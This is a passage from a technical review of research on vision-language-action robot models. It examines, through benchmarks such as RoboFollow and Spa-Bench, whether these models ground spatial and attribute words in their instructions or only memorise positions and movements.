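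The VLAs in the study answered by placing a cube on one of two boards. Kachaev and colleagues ran every item twice, swapping the boards the second time, so that a policy with a fixed side preference would score 50%. OpenVLA scored 89% on colour, so its arm could go either way when the instruction named a colour. It scored 49% on telling the time, where Prismatic scored 96%. OpenVLA's rightward default is therefore probably not a general tendency of the arm. It may appear mainly when the words in the instruction do not help the policy choose.

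The comparison is imperfect because stating a red board's position is a different task from choosing a board when told "left". A robot model can also choose well even if the VLM it was built from scored poorly. PaliGemma, the VLM that π0 started from, scored 47% on the colour question, while π0 scored 86% by moving the cube.

A model's words and movements can also conflict. *Says Left, Reaches Right* (2026) studied a VLA for a two-armed robot that writes a short plan before it moves. Researchers altered the network's internal activity to replace one side with the other. They tested 21 cases in which the robot normally reached and the plan named a side, and the alteration changed the named side in 17. In 8 of those 17, the robot still reached with the arm named in the instruction, and in the other 9 it stopped reaching. It never reached with the other arm. "Left" and "right" refer here to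 the robot's arms, not to objects on a table, and the stops may be a side effect of disturbing the network. Even so, the result suggests that fixing a model's spatial language would not be enough to redirect its movements.

### Newer VLAs

Other models besides OpenVLA also fail to use spatial words, though the newer tests don't exactly repeat the matched-pair design. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 VLAs trained on LIBERO, with 50 rollouts in each scenario. The models averaged 13.0% on spatial reasoning, the lowest of the six abilities tested, but they were already weak on tasks that resembled LIBERO's own. The spatial reasoning score also covers distances and changed positions, and it counts missed grasps as failures.

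*RoboSPA* (Fan, Zhang et al., 2026) comes closer to isolating the choice of target. In one group of simulated tasks, the instruction identifies the object to pick up by its direction from another object, such as a can beside a second can. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on 250 demonstrations per task, so lack of practice is a weaker explanation for failure than it was for OpenVLA. With two candidate objects, π0.5 succeeded in 33% of rollouts and X-VLA, a smaller model, in 40%. On the hardest level, those rates were 10% and 14%.

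To compare scenes with different numbers of objects, Fan and colleagues subtract the score that guessing would give:

corrected score = 100 × (success rate − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

Here n is the number of objects, and zero means no better than guessing. On the direction tasks, π0.5 scored −34 with two candidates and about zero on the harder reported levels. The correction does not remove the effect of grasping errors, so a policy that always chose the correct one of two objects but gripped it only half the time would also score zero.

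The video review of failed rollouts, which covered up to 20 failures per task on the hardest level, is more informative. In the spatial tasks, wrong-target errors made up over 70% of the errors for both π0.5 and X-VLA. This is similar to OpenVLA's 93%, although these tasks also cover shape, distance and counting. The category scores pool all directions, so they cannot show whether the newer models have a default side.

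Results on the same benchmark suggest that demonstrations can teach a policy some spatial language, but that the ability to choose by position does not carry over easily to another viewpoint. When the instruction gave the target's position from the robot's own view, success was between 68% and 75% at every level, even as the number of objects grew. When it gave the position from another viewpoint, with the same kinds and numbers of objects, π0.5 succeeded in only 38% to 41% of trials.

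## RoboFollow: scenes where only the instruction picks the task

Training does little to teach a policy what instructions mean if the policy can identify the task from the image alone. The test on OpenVLA presented two possible targets only after training. In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) also included this ambiguity in the training data. Up to 16 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot start from the same arrangement of objects. They fine-tuned nine robot models, seven VLAs and two WAMs, on 50 demonstrations of each task, 3,750 in all.

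### Scene entropy

Scene entropy is the uncertainty about the task that remains for someone who knows the starting scene but not the instruction. The unit is the bit. Two equally likely tasks make one bit of uncertainty, and each doubling of the number of tasks adds another. Guo and colleagues calculate it from the training data:

H(T | S) = −Σₛ p(s) Σₜ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s)

T is the task and S is the starting scene. The term p(s) is the share of demonstrations that begin in scene s, and p(t | s) is the share of those that show task t. A paraphrase does not count as a new task, and a random shift of a centimetre or two does not count as a new scene. If every task has the same number of demonstrations, the formula reduces to

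H = Σₛ (Kₛ / K) log₂ Kₛ

where Kₛ is the number of tasks that share scene s and K is the total number of tasks. RoboFollow's 75 tasks fall into six groups, four with 16 tasks each, one with 7 and one with 4:

H = (64/75) × log₂ 16 + (7/75) × log₂ 7 + (4/75) × log₂ 4 = 3.413 + 0.262 + 0.107 = 3.782 bits

This is about as uncertain as a choice among 14 equally likely tasks. For LIBERO, the same calculation gives zero bits for the Spatial and Object suites, where each starting scene has only one task. It gives 0.200 bits for Long and 3.322 bits for Goal, where ten tasks share a scene. The average over the four suites is 0.880 bits, less than the 1 bit of a fair coin toss.

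The grouping also limits how well a policy can do without the instruction, since it can complete at most one task per scene. On RoboFollow, that is 6 of the 75 tasks, or 8%. The limit is 10% on LIBERO's Goal suite and 90% on Long. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLA on LIBERO with the instructions removed, and the results fit these limits. The VLA scored 9.8% on Goal and at least 86% on the other three suites. Grachev and colleagues' copying policy also failed only on Goal when it was run without its instruction.

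High entropy forces a policy to use the instruction, but not to connect its words to objects. If the layout never changes in training, a policy can learn one fixed movement for each sentence. LIBERO's Goal suite has nearly as much entropy as RoboFollow, yet π0.5 fell to 38% there when objects swapped places. RoboFollow therefore also needs tests in which repeating the learned movement fails.

### Four kinds of scene, four levels of change

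The tasks belong to four families, each with its own set of objects.

| Scene family | Objects on the table | What the instruction specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | Similar-looking blocks, two balls and a cylinder | A block by its place, such as "to the right of the red ball" |
| Attributes | Large and small cubes and cylinders in red and blue, and two bowls | An object by colour, size, shape or rank, such as "the rightmost cube" |
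| Route and orientation | Four coloured slabs | Which slab to pass over or avoid, and which way the moved slab should face |
| Sequence and logic | Cubes, spheres, cylinders and a bowl | "First A then B", "not A", or "if A then B, otherwise C" |

Guo and colleagues test each family at four levels. L0 repeats the training conditions. L1 keeps the instruction but swaps the positions of objects. In the spatial family, for example, the red and green balls swap places while the blocks stay where they are, so "the block to the right of the red ball" is now a different block. L2 keeps the training layout but changes the instruction, usually to a combination of words absent from the training data. One such instruction refers to the block to the left of the red cylinder, which the training instructions describe as the block to the right of the red ball. L3 changes both the layout and the instruction.

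The demonstrations include every movement the tests require. A robot that fails at L1 or L2 therefore wasn't asked to make an unfamiliar movement, though it may have been given an unfamiliar image or instruction.

RoboFollow scores the choice of target separately from the quality of the handling. A program divides each rollout into up to three stages, such as going to the right object, doing the specified thing with it, and finishing cleanly. At each stage, the robot earns Intent credit for going for the object, place, route or branch specified in the instruction, even if its grip slips, and Execution credit for completing the stage. The finishing stage is worth 20%, which the robot loses if it takes further actions that nobody asked for. A robot that handles the wrong object loses credit even if the final scene looks right.

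Both scores include partial credit, so an Intent score of 50% doesn't mean the robot chose correctly in half of the rollouts. Guo and colleagues also report a completion rate, which is closer to an ordinary success rate.

### When the objects trade places

π0.5 had the highest average Intent score of the nine models. Its scores by family and level were:

| Scene family | L0: as in training | L1: objects moved | L2: new instruction | L3: both |
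|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 99.1% | 45.5% | 58.0% | 44.9% |
| Attributes | 100.0% | 77.5% | 32.4% | 34.2% |
| Route and orientation | 85.0% | 66.9% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Sequence and logic | 84.1% | 34.0% | 33.6% | 22.9% |

Poor motor control explains little of π0.5's drop on spatial relations, because its Execution score at L1 was 43.8%, almost the same as its Intent score. π0 did far worse, and its Intent score on spatial relations fell from 98.2% at L0 to 0.0% at L1. Five other models also scored 0.0% at L1, and four of those had scored between 71% and 83% at L0. The fifth, a faster-running variant of OpenVLA, had barely learned the tasks.

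A score of zero is more informative than a score near chance. A policy that chose blocks at random would still go to the right one about a third of the time if there were three. To be wrong every time, the arm has to be consistently going somewhere else. A memorised position would have this effect, because the swap makes the instruction refer to a different block from the one in training, so an arm that returns to the old spot is always wrong. Emukpere and colleagues' policy did the same on held-out pairings.

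An arm that froze when it saw an unfamiliar image would also score zero, but that is unlikely here because π0 scored 77.5% at L1 in the attributes family, where objects also trade places. π0 could find a moved object by its colour, size or shape, but not a block that it had to locate from the position of a ball.

L1 is a better test than L3 of whether a policy understands a spatial relation. Four models that scored zero on spatial relations at L1 scored between 36% and 46% at L3, even though L3 changes more. The layout probably explains the higher scores. At L3 the balls have traded places, so the green ball stands where the red ball stood in training, and "the block to the right of the green ball" is the one that was to the right of the red ball. The training instructions used "to the right of" to pick out a block only in relation to the red ball, so a policy that had learned "right" as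 one fixed spot would succeed. π0.5 also scored higher at L3 than at L1 when given an empty instruction (17.4% against 0.5%), which suggests that its habitual movements happen to fit the L3 tests better.

In the attributes family, new instructions hurt performance more than new layouts did. For example, π0.5 had learned to pick up "the rightmost cube", which was small and red, and other training instructions used the words "red" and "cube". One test asked for "the red cube", a new combination of these words, in the same scene and with the same required movement as in training. On tests of this kind, π0.5 had an Intent score of 32.4% and π0 had 36.3%.

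No model completed more than 2% of the L2 route tasks, but this result is harder to interpret. One test replaces "avoid passing over the red slab" with "pass over the green slab", which means the same thing only because the benchmark allows just two routes. A person new to the set-up might not guess that.

The sequence and logic family was difficult for most models even under training conditions. Its instructions are short, unlike the chains of commands in other benchmarks. One L1 test uses an instruction whose condition depends on an object in the bowl and removes that object, so the robot should carry out the "otherwise" part. At L1, π0.5 fell from 84.1% to 34.0%, and π0 from 84.1% to 26.5%. At L3, they scored about 23% each. The published scores combine sequences, negations and conditions, so they don't show which of the three is hardest for the models.

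### What an empty instruction does

A control with an empty instruction shows that the models do pay some attention to language, despite these falls. Averaged over all families and levels, π0.5's Intent score dropped from 55.7% to 12.3% without an instruction, and its completion rate from 47.3% to 5.2%. In the spatial family at L0, it completed 6.3% of tasks without an instruction, or one in 16, the rate a robot would get by always performing the same task.

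π0.5 therefore uses its instruction a great deal. In the spatial family, it appears to use a sentence partly as a description and partly as a label for a movement. π0's scores fit the label alone.

### A pilot on a real arm

Guo and colleagues also ran a small test of π0.5 on a real robot with the attribute objects, using eight instructions from the training set and eight held-out ones, with five rollouts each. The robot succeeded in 20 of 40 rollouts on the training instructions and 6 of 40 on the held-out ones. If the rollouts are treated as independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are 35% to 65% and 7% to 29%.

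Stacking one object on another is harder than picking one up, and half of the training instructions were for stacking, compared with a quarter of the held-out ones. The held-out set should therefore have been easier. On the pick-up instructions alone, the robot succeeded in 14 of 20 rollouts on the training set and 6 of 30 on the held-out set.

All six held-out successes came from two instructions, "the blue cube" (4 of 5) and "the larger blue object" (2 of 5). When told to pick up "the red cube", the robot never did, and in one rollout it tried to take the blue cube instead. Yet when told to pick up "the rightmost cube", it succeeded in all five rollouts. In the simulated scene, the rightmost cube is the red one. If the real table had the same layout, the arm could reach and grip the red cube and failed only because the instruction described it differently.

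The pilot used five rollouts per instruction and one trained copy of the model, which is too small a sample to reliably estimate the size of the drop. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) describes a similar real-robot test, with 11 tasks that share a box, a plate and a towel basket. It changes the scene and the wording of the instruction separately.

### Remedies that did not work

A robot arm has little chance of following an instruction if the VLM inside its VLA cannot perceive the scene correctly. Guo and colleagues therefore wrote 20 questions about the attributes scene, including one about the colour of the leftmost bowl. PaliGemma, the VLM from which π0.5 started, answered one correctly. The VLM inside π0.5 answered two before fine-tuning on RoboFollow and three afterwards. Qwen3-VL, a newer VLM with four billion parameters, answered 19.

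They then connected Qwen3-VL to the action head of GR00T, a VLA from NVIDIA, and fine-tuned the combined model, Qwen-GR00T, on the attributes family alone. They trained π0.5 on the same data for comparison and tried three further remedies. The table shows Intent scores.

| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.6% | 75.7% | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| π0.5 with classifier-free guidance (scale 1.2) | 55.9% | 50.4% | 31.2% | 31.2% |
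| Qwen-GR00T | 67.9% | 6.3% | 31.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-GR00T, also trained on general picture questions | 60.1% | 3.5% | 26.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen-GR00T, also trained on questions about the scene | 68.2% | 0.0% | 21.8% | 0.0% |
| LangForce | 65.1% | 6.3% | 18.6% | 0.0% |

The robot model built on the VLM that answered 19 questions performed much worse than the one built on the VLM that answered three. The VLM isn't the only difference between them, since π0.5 had also learned from a large and varied collection of robot data and Qwen-GR00T has a different action head. But the comparison shows that a VLM's ability to answer questions about a scene is not enough for an arm to act on the answers.

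Part of that ability may also disappear during robot training. Lian and colleagues found that after robot training, a VLA of the same design answered a mathematics problem with repetitive gibberish, although the original VLM had solved it. Question-answering co-training, which mixes questions about pictures with the demonstrations, is meant to prevent this. In RoboFollow, co-training on general picture questions lowered the L0 score by nearly eight points, while questions about the scene left it about the same. Both kinds lowered the L1 score, which was already poor.

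LangForce tackles the problem that scene entropy describes. Write v for the camera images, ℓ for the instruction and a for the movement. Lian and colleagues start from Bayes' rule:

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(ℓ | a, v) × p(a | v) / p(ℓ | v)

If the picture already reveals the instruction, knowing the movement adds nothing, so p(ℓ | a, v) is about equal to p(ℓ | v). The two cancel and leave p(a | v), a policy that depends on the images alone. The amount that the instruction can tell the policy about the movement, beyond what the images show, has an upper limit:

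I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction given the images, which is close to scene entropy. Where it is zero, ordinary imitation learning cannot teach the policy to use the instruction.

LangForce trains the network along two paths at once. On one, 64 learned inputs take in information from the images alone, and on the other they also take in information from the instruction. An extra term in the training objective rewards the inputs for carrying information about the instruction that the images don't already supply. In tests by Lian and colleagues, this raised the average success rate on four SimplerEnv tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%. On a real arm that had to pick up a named vegetable, success rose from 71 to 97 of 120 rollouts.

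LangForce did no better than plain Qwen-GR00T at any level of RoboFollow, likely because the shortcut it removes is already missing there. With 16 tasks in one scene, the policy must use the instruction anyway, and LangForce doesn't reward it more for linking "cube" to cubes than for linking the whole sentence to a movement. Guo and colleagues similarly suggest that the method strengthens the statistical link between text and motion without teaching what the parts of the text mean.

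Classifier-free guidance is applied during the rollout, not in training. The policy computes its movement with and without the instruction, then exaggerates the difference. At a guidance scale of 1.2, π0.5's score under training conditions fell from 93.6% to 55.9%, and at 1.5 it fell to 43.6%. The movement computed without an instruction is a sensible baseline when the image nearly determines the task, but in RoboFollow it is a guess among 16 tasks, so guidance mostly amplifies noise.

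### The training layouts nobody varied

Guo and colleagues then tested whether π0.5 had received too little training on the attributes family. Doubling the demonstrations from 25 to 50 per task raised its Intent score by four to six points at every level, but the gap between L0 and L2 stayed at about 55 points. Using five wordings per instruction instead of one raised L1 from 72.8% to 79.0% and L3 from 41.5% to 53.0%, while L2 barely changed. Longer training improved L0 and L2 and slightly worsened L1.

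Most of the training tasks in a RoboFollow family begin from a single arrangement, apart from small random shifts, as they do in LIBERO. "The block to the right of the red ball" and "the block in that spot" therefore always refer to the same block, and the demonstrations cannot teach a policy the difference. RoboFollow shows that ambiguous scenes are not enough to teach the meaning of spatial words, but it does not test whether ambiguous scenes in many layouts would be. Singh and Kanjilal's RageVLA, which was trained on LIBERO scenes with nearly everything moved, suggests that varied layouts can partly teach object names and, to a lesser extent, spatial phrases.

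### Better wording, broader data

Two other lines of work report large improvements in following instructions. One is a paper from the same laboratory as RoboFollow, *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, August 2026), which addresses sensitivity to wording. It uses LIBERO-Para, which rewords the instructions of LIBERO's Goal suite and keeps the tasks and scenes the same. A Chinese news report about the work, 机器之心's *反击VLA中「L」无用论* (2026), puts the improvement at 20 to 40% in its headline.

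Rewording the instructions reduced the success rate of VLA-Adapter, a small model, from 98.2% to 46.8%. Yin and Zhang found that the right task was often still recognisable inside the network. When they replaced the network's internal signal for the reworded instruction with the one for the original, the success rate in paired runs rose from 60% to 96%. The action head had apparently learned to respond to only one precise form of the signal.

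Their fix passes the instruction through a separate text model that never receives the images, so the same sentence produces the same signal whatever the images show. They then train a new action head from scratch. With these changes, and with only the original wordings used in training, success on the reworded tasks rose from 46.8% to 70.9% for VLA-Adapter and from 4.5% to 49.1% for SmolVLA, but only from 73.6% to 75.6% for π0.5.

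These gains don't contradict RoboFollow, because in LIBERO-Para the objects stay where they were. A policy that treats each sentence as a label would also improve if it became better at recognising paraphrases of that label, but it would still reach for the old position after a swap.

The stronger challenge comes from Physical Intelligence, the company that develops π0 and π0.5. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a successor to these models on demonstrations from many kinds of robot and home, on failed attempts, and on videos of people. The training prompts describe each example in much more detail than a short instruction does. They can also include a subgoal image, which a separate image model generates to show how the scene should look a few seconds later.

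π0.7 was tested in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, with sequences of three to six instructions. It followed clearly more of them than π0.5 and the intermediate π0.6 did. It also did better with unusual descriptions, such as "the fruit on the largest plate". Two further tests reversed what the training data showed. In one, the robot had to put dishes in the rubbish and rubbish in the dish bin. In the other, it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when every demonstration went from fridge to microwave. π0.7 improved on the older models in both, although it needed the subgoal images to succeed at the second. A policy that always ran the same routine in a given scene would have failed these tests.

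Broad data seems to be part of the reason. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied 20% of their robot data, performance on new short tasks fell substantially, while removing a random 20% did much less harm. The experiment used tasks such as pressing the plunger on a coffee press, so it is better evidence about new actions than about spatial words. They put success at 60% to 80% on unseen tasks, compared with more than 90% on many familiar ones, but concede that it is hard to be sure which tasks are really unseen in such a large dataset.

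Their results also make π0.5 harder to assess. The older models also succeeded on plain instructions such as "put the spoon to the left of the fork". The copy of π0.5 that scored 45.5% on RoboFollow had just been fine-tuned on a few fixed layouts, which may have replaced a more flexible use of spatial words with memorised positions. The company's test may also never have required the arm to go somewhere other than its usual place. Guo and colleagues did not test π0.7. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has let outside users fine-tune its latest models on their own data through a trial programme with a waiting list.

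## Spa-Bench: spatial instructions on a real arm

RoboFollow's trial on a physical robot had only 80 rollouts, and most of its instructions picked out objects by colour, size or shape. In October 2026, Tien-Smith and two colleagues at Imperial College London released Spa-Bench, a much larger test of spatial instructions on a real arm. They recorded 1,200 demonstrations, trained five policies on them and scored 2,892 rollouts. They wanted to separate policies that misread a spatial phrase from policies that cannot make the movement.

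The arm is an SO-101, which hobbyists build from 3D-printed parts and six small motors, five for the joints and one for the gripper. Hickok (2026) puts the cost of the parts at $120 to $150 in *SO-101 Bench*, compared with about $4,900 for one ALOHA arm, a common research model. The researchers recorded about 5.7 hours of demonstrations in a windowless room with fixed lights and cameras, using 27 objects such as cups, pens, crushed cans and toy airplanes.

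### Six tasks, one kind of movement

In every task the robot picks up an object and puts it down, usually in a bowl. The tasks differ in the phrase the robot has to interpret.

| Task | Example instruction | Example of a pairing kept out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Object State | "Place the closed white cup in the bowl" | "Upside-down" with the white cup |
| Relative Size | "Place the smallest object in the bowl" | "Largest" with the green block |
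| Referential Description | "Place the pencil sharpener furthest from the yellow pen in the bowl" | "In between" with a pencil sharpener |
| Relational Placement | "Place the green pen to the left of the red block" | Any direction with the green pen and red block |
| Ordinal Position | "Place the third object from the left in the bowl" | The green pen as third of four |
| Counting | "Leave exactly two objects in the bowl" | Going from two objects to one |

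Left and right are defined from the robot's viewpoint in both the demonstrations and the tests, so a policy can learn that they are reversed in images from the camera that faces the robot.

The pen counts as "to the left of" the block if it is within 3 inches of the block and within 45 degrees either side of directly left. This area is a quarter of the circle around the block, so a robot that put the pen down at a random spot within 3 inches of the block would succeed about 25% of the time.

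### Pairings kept out of training

For each task, the researchers drew a grid with spatial ideas along one side and objects, pairs of objects or types of movement along the other. They trained the policies on most of the cells and held out a few for testing, including the upside-down white cup. During training, a policy receives spatial instructions about other upside-down objects, such as a striped cup. Its training data also shows the arm putting an upside-down white cup in the bowl, but under the instruction "Move a white cup into the bowl." Training therefore covers the cup, the idea and the movement, but no spatial instruction combines "upside-down" with the white cup. In the test, an upright and an upside-down white cup stand on the table, and the robot has to take the upside-down one.

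Emukpere and colleagues used the same logic in simulation when they held out pairings of an object's name and its place on the table. Spa-Bench instead pairs objects with descriptions, so a policy that remembers only where each object usually stands has no particular advantage on familiar pairings.

Policies had 20 rollouts per task on familiar pairings and 50 on held-out ones. Two of the five policies barely learned the tasks. VLA-0, which writes its movements as text, failed all 72 of its rollouts on familiar pairings, and a version of GR00T N1.7 with every part retrained succeeded in 25 of 120. The researchers did not test these two on held-out pairings, because failing a new pairing is uninformative when a policy can't do the familiar version. The other three were MolmoAct2, π0.5 and a second version of GR00T N1.7, whose language model stayed frozen during training.

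| Policy | Familiar pairings | Held-out pairings | Held-out pairings, 120 selected scenes | Same 120 scenes, target named outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 73.3% | 52.0% | 60.8% | 89.2% |
| π0.5 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 45.0% | 83.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 (language model frozen) | 67.5% | 44.3% | 41.7% | 81.7% |

### Where the fall comes from

Each policy scores 21 to 28 points lower on held-out pairings than on familiar ones, but the drop varies widely across tasks. The next table pools the three policies, for a total of 60 rollouts per task on familiar pairings, 150 on held-out ones and 60 with the target named.

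| Task | Familiar | Held-out | Target named outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 58% | 0% | 65% |
| Object State | 85% | 49% | 95% |
| Relative Size | 88% | 59% | 98% |
| Referential Description | 72% | 53% | 70% |
| Relational Placement | 72% | 67% | 87% |
| Ordinal Position | 43% | 47% | 93% |

Counting accounts for much of the overall drop. With counting excluded, MolmoAct2 loses 14 points, π0.5 loses 22 and GR00T loses 16.

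In 148 of the 150 held-out counting rollouts, the robot made no attempt at the task. This may be because both held-out tasks, going from two objects in the bowl to one and from two to three, start with two objects. If the other counting demonstrations also add or remove a single object, none of them start with two objects in the bowl, and a bowl of two appears only at the end, once the arm has finished. A policy that chooses actions from the current images could then learn to stay still when the bowl holds two objects, whatever number the instruction gives.

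Ordinal Position differs from the other failures because the policies were already poor at it on familiar pairings. They scored 43% and 47%, while guessing would succeed 25% to 50% of the time because the rows had two to four objects. Of the 79 failures on held-out pairings, 74 were wrong-target errors. When the instruction named the object, the arm reached and grasped the right one in 93% of rollouts.

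Object State failures were also almost all wrong-target errors (75 of 77), in which the robot took a cup or container of the right kind but in the wrong state. π0.5 and GR00T succeeded in only 35 of their 100 combined rollouts. An arm that picked at random between the two candidates in each scene and never fumbled would do that badly in fewer than one in 500 such sets of rollouts, so these policies favoured the wrong candidate. The demonstrations may explain this. Whenever a spatial instruction in training mentioned the white cup's state, the correct cup was open, closed or upright, so a policy could follow all of those instructions by learning to avoid the upside-down cup. However, MolmoAct2 succeeded in 38 of 50 rollouts, so the same demonstrations were enough for one model to apply "upside-down" to a new object most of the time.

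The policies did much better at putting an object on a given side of another one. On held-out pairings in Relational Placement, GR00T succeeded in 78% of rollouts and π0.5 in 72%, both slightly above their scores on familiar pairings, while MolmoAct2 dropped from 80% to 50%. All three scores are well above the 25% expected from choosing a side at random. The new pairing was a mild change, since the demonstrations also show the green pen being placed on each side of a pink marker, and only the object it goes next to changes. In 32 of the 39 failures by π0.5 and MolmoAct2, the policy went to the correct object but got the final position wrong.

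In simulation, OpenVLA had trouble choosing between the left-hand and right-hand cans, which is closer to Ordinal Position than to placement. The Spa-Bench scores pool the four directions, so they don't show whether any policy defaults to one side.

### Naming the target outright

For 20 of the 50 held-out scenes in each task, the researchers set up the same objects again and gave a direct instruction that named the target. Success rose by 28.3 points for MolmoAct2, 38.3 for π0.5 and 40.0 for GR00T. The counting task inflates these gains because the policies failed all of its held-out rollouts. On the 100 scenes from the other tasks, the gains are 18 points for MolmoAct2, 35 for π0.5 and 36 for GR00T.

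The arm could therefore make most of the movements it had failed to make under the spatial instruction. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from removing the spatial reasoning. Extra practice can't explain the gain, because the direct instructions were rarer in training than the spatial ones. But the policies had practised the direct instructions with the same objects, whereas the held-out spatial instructions were new to them. Even spatial instructions with familiar pairings scored 14 to 16 points below the direct ones, though in different scenes, which suggests that unfamiliar wording is only part of the problem.

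Some controls may also have been easier because their instructions were less specific. In the demonstrations, the direct version of a placement is "Place the green pen next to the red block", which doesn't specify a side, and the direct version for cups is "Move a white cup into the bowl", which either of two white cups would satisfy. If the controls used the same wording, they show that the arm can handle the objects but are less demanding than the spatial instructions. Ordinal Position is the cleanest comparison because its objects are all different, so each name identifies exactly one.

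To check that the gap did not depend on particular sentences, Tien-Smith and colleagues reworded both kinds of instruction for 60 of the scenes.

| Policy | Spatial, original | Spatial, reworded | Direct, original | Direct, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 65.0% | 50.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| π0.5 | 48.3% | 41.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 48.3% | 38.3% | 81.7% | 70.0% |

After rewording, the gap between spatial and direct instructions was at least 30 points for every policy. Rewording lowered all three spatial scores, but the smallest drop, for π0.5, was only four rollouts in 60, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

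In another test, the policies had to apply a familiar spatial phrase to an object from one of the other tasks. Success across five tasks fell from 64–70% to 53–55%, though the scenes were not matched, so differences in layout may explain some of the drop. Every demonstration with the juggling ball ended with the ball in the bowl, yet none of the policies took it there when the instruction asked for it beside another object, which is evidence against simple habit.

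### When the right response is to stay still

Sometimes a robot should do nothing, because the table already matches the instruction or because the instruction refers to something that isn't there. Tien-Smith and colleagues included 20 such scenes in every task except Relative Size. In these scenes, a rollout succeeds if the arm and gripper make no movement towards carrying out a task. For Relational Placement, they added 20 scenes in which the two objects were also close together but on the wrong side of each other, so the robot had to move.

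| Scene | Right response | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bowl already holds the right number | Stay still | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| The object is already on the right side | Stay still | 95% | 80% | 75% |
| The row has no such position | Stay still | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No object is in the named state | Stay still | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No object fits the description | Stay still | 0% | 0% | 15% |
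| The object is close by but on the wrong side | Move it | 5% | 15% | 5% |

Given the last row, the second row is no longer good evidence that the policies check whether a relation holds. An arm that never moved would score 100% when the object is already in place and 0% when it needs moving, an average of 50%. The three policies average 50%, 47.5% and 40%.

The policies do not always stay still, since they succeeded in 50% to 80% of ordinary placement rollouts. The researchers conclude that the policies tend to stay still when the two objects are near each other, because the table looks like this at the end of a demonstration, as does a bowl holding two objects. The 80% to 85% on Counting may also come from staying still, because the same policies did so in nearly every held-out scene where they should have added or removed an object.

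Inaction can also come from idle time at the start of the training demonstrations. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained four kinds of policy on one pick-and-place task with an SO-101. SmolVLA's arm never started moving in 47% of rollouts. Another policy hardly ever started until Cowling cut the seconds before the operator moved in each demonstration, which largely fixed the problem. Tien-Smith and colleagues had the same problem in early runs. They cut the idle openings from the data for the GR00T version in the tables, but not for π0.5 or MolmoAct2. All three stood still on held-out counts, so idle openings are unlikely to be the main cause there.

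The zeros in the table come from the opposite problem, moving when there is nothing to do. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026), Jang, Choi and colleagues gave six robot models trained on LIBERO an empty instruction in scenes that allowed ten tasks. All six moved in all 200 rollouts, and five of them completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94% of rollouts. Two versions of GR00T also received impossible requests such as "eat the cream cheese", and completed some other task in 61% and 73% of rollouts. The models could follow a valid instruction, and the two GR00T versions switched to a different task in over 90% of rollouts when the instruction changed, so the words affected which task the arm did but not whether it started.

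Jang and colleagues trace this to the training data, in which every recording shows a person doing a task and none shows the arm waiting. The same is true of Spa-Bench, whose stay-still scenes have no counterpart in the demonstrations. They tried three remedies:

- They put "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction. This stopped none of the six models, and it cut SmolVLA's success on its normal tasks from 75.5% to 1%.
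- They computed the first chunk of movements twice, with the given instruction and with an empty one, and held the arm still if the two were nearly the same. For five models this blocked at least 96% of empty or meaningless instructions and no more than 5% of real ones. For π0.5 it blocked 22% of real instructions and let through 34% of rollouts with the instruction "xxx".
- They retrained GR00T with some instructions replaced by empty or meaningless ones and a target of no movement. It then completed no tasks on such inputs, although its arm often drifted. When an instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene, it still completed some task in 66% to 70% of rollouts.

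Retraining of this kind would probably not help with Spa-Bench's impossible instructions, which read like ordinary tasks.

A robot can fail an impossible task without having refused it, and a success score does not distinguish the two. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave eight VLAs LIBERO instructions with a false premise, such as a wrong position for an object. The models' success rates on the original task fell by 17 to 56 percentage points. In tasks that a model completed with the correct instruction but failed with the false one, the arm often still went towards the original object, and its first 20 movements stayed close to those of the successful run.

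The general models that plan for robots have a similar weakness when they answer in words. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), Yeke, Temirel and colleagues gave VLMs photographs with instructions that a robot should not carry out, and the best model abstained on 39.0% of them. Adding a policy on when to abstain, with examples, raised one robot planner's abstention rate from 18.2% to 93.6%, so prompting helped it far more than it helped the VLAs. The test includes only instructions that the planner should refuse, so it doesn't measure whether the prompt also made the planner refuse good ones.

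### The limits of the test, and two ways past the gap

Spa-Bench tests one arm in one room, with a small vocabulary and at most five objects to choose from in each scene. People reset each scene by hand from reference photographs, so the policies did not face exactly the same layouts. The evaluators used their judgment to pick the main cause of each failure, and some failures have several causes. Each policy has 20 rollouts in many of the cells above, and a score of 10 in 20 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 30% to 70%. When Cowling tested the same trained policy twice on the same ten placements, the two results differed by two successes on average. The policies differ in data processing and training recipe as well as design, so it is hard to say why one beats another.

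Every Spa-Bench instruction has a single step, so the benchmark does not test whether a policy can do steps in order or track a hidden object.

Better use of the same demonstrations can narrow the gap on held-out pairings. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) used four cubes and four plates in matching colours, and demonstrated only the four same-colour combinations on a real arm. After ordinary fine-tuning, π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 rollouts on those four combinations and 9 of 60 on the other twelve. Told to put the blue cube on the green plate, it put the blue cube on the blue plate. The cube's colour always determined the plate's in the demonstrations, so the policy never needed to use the plate colour in the instruction. Spa-Bench's demonstrations cover a much larger share of the combinations, pairing each state word with three of the four objects, which may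 be why its policies' success rates fell less on held-out pairings.

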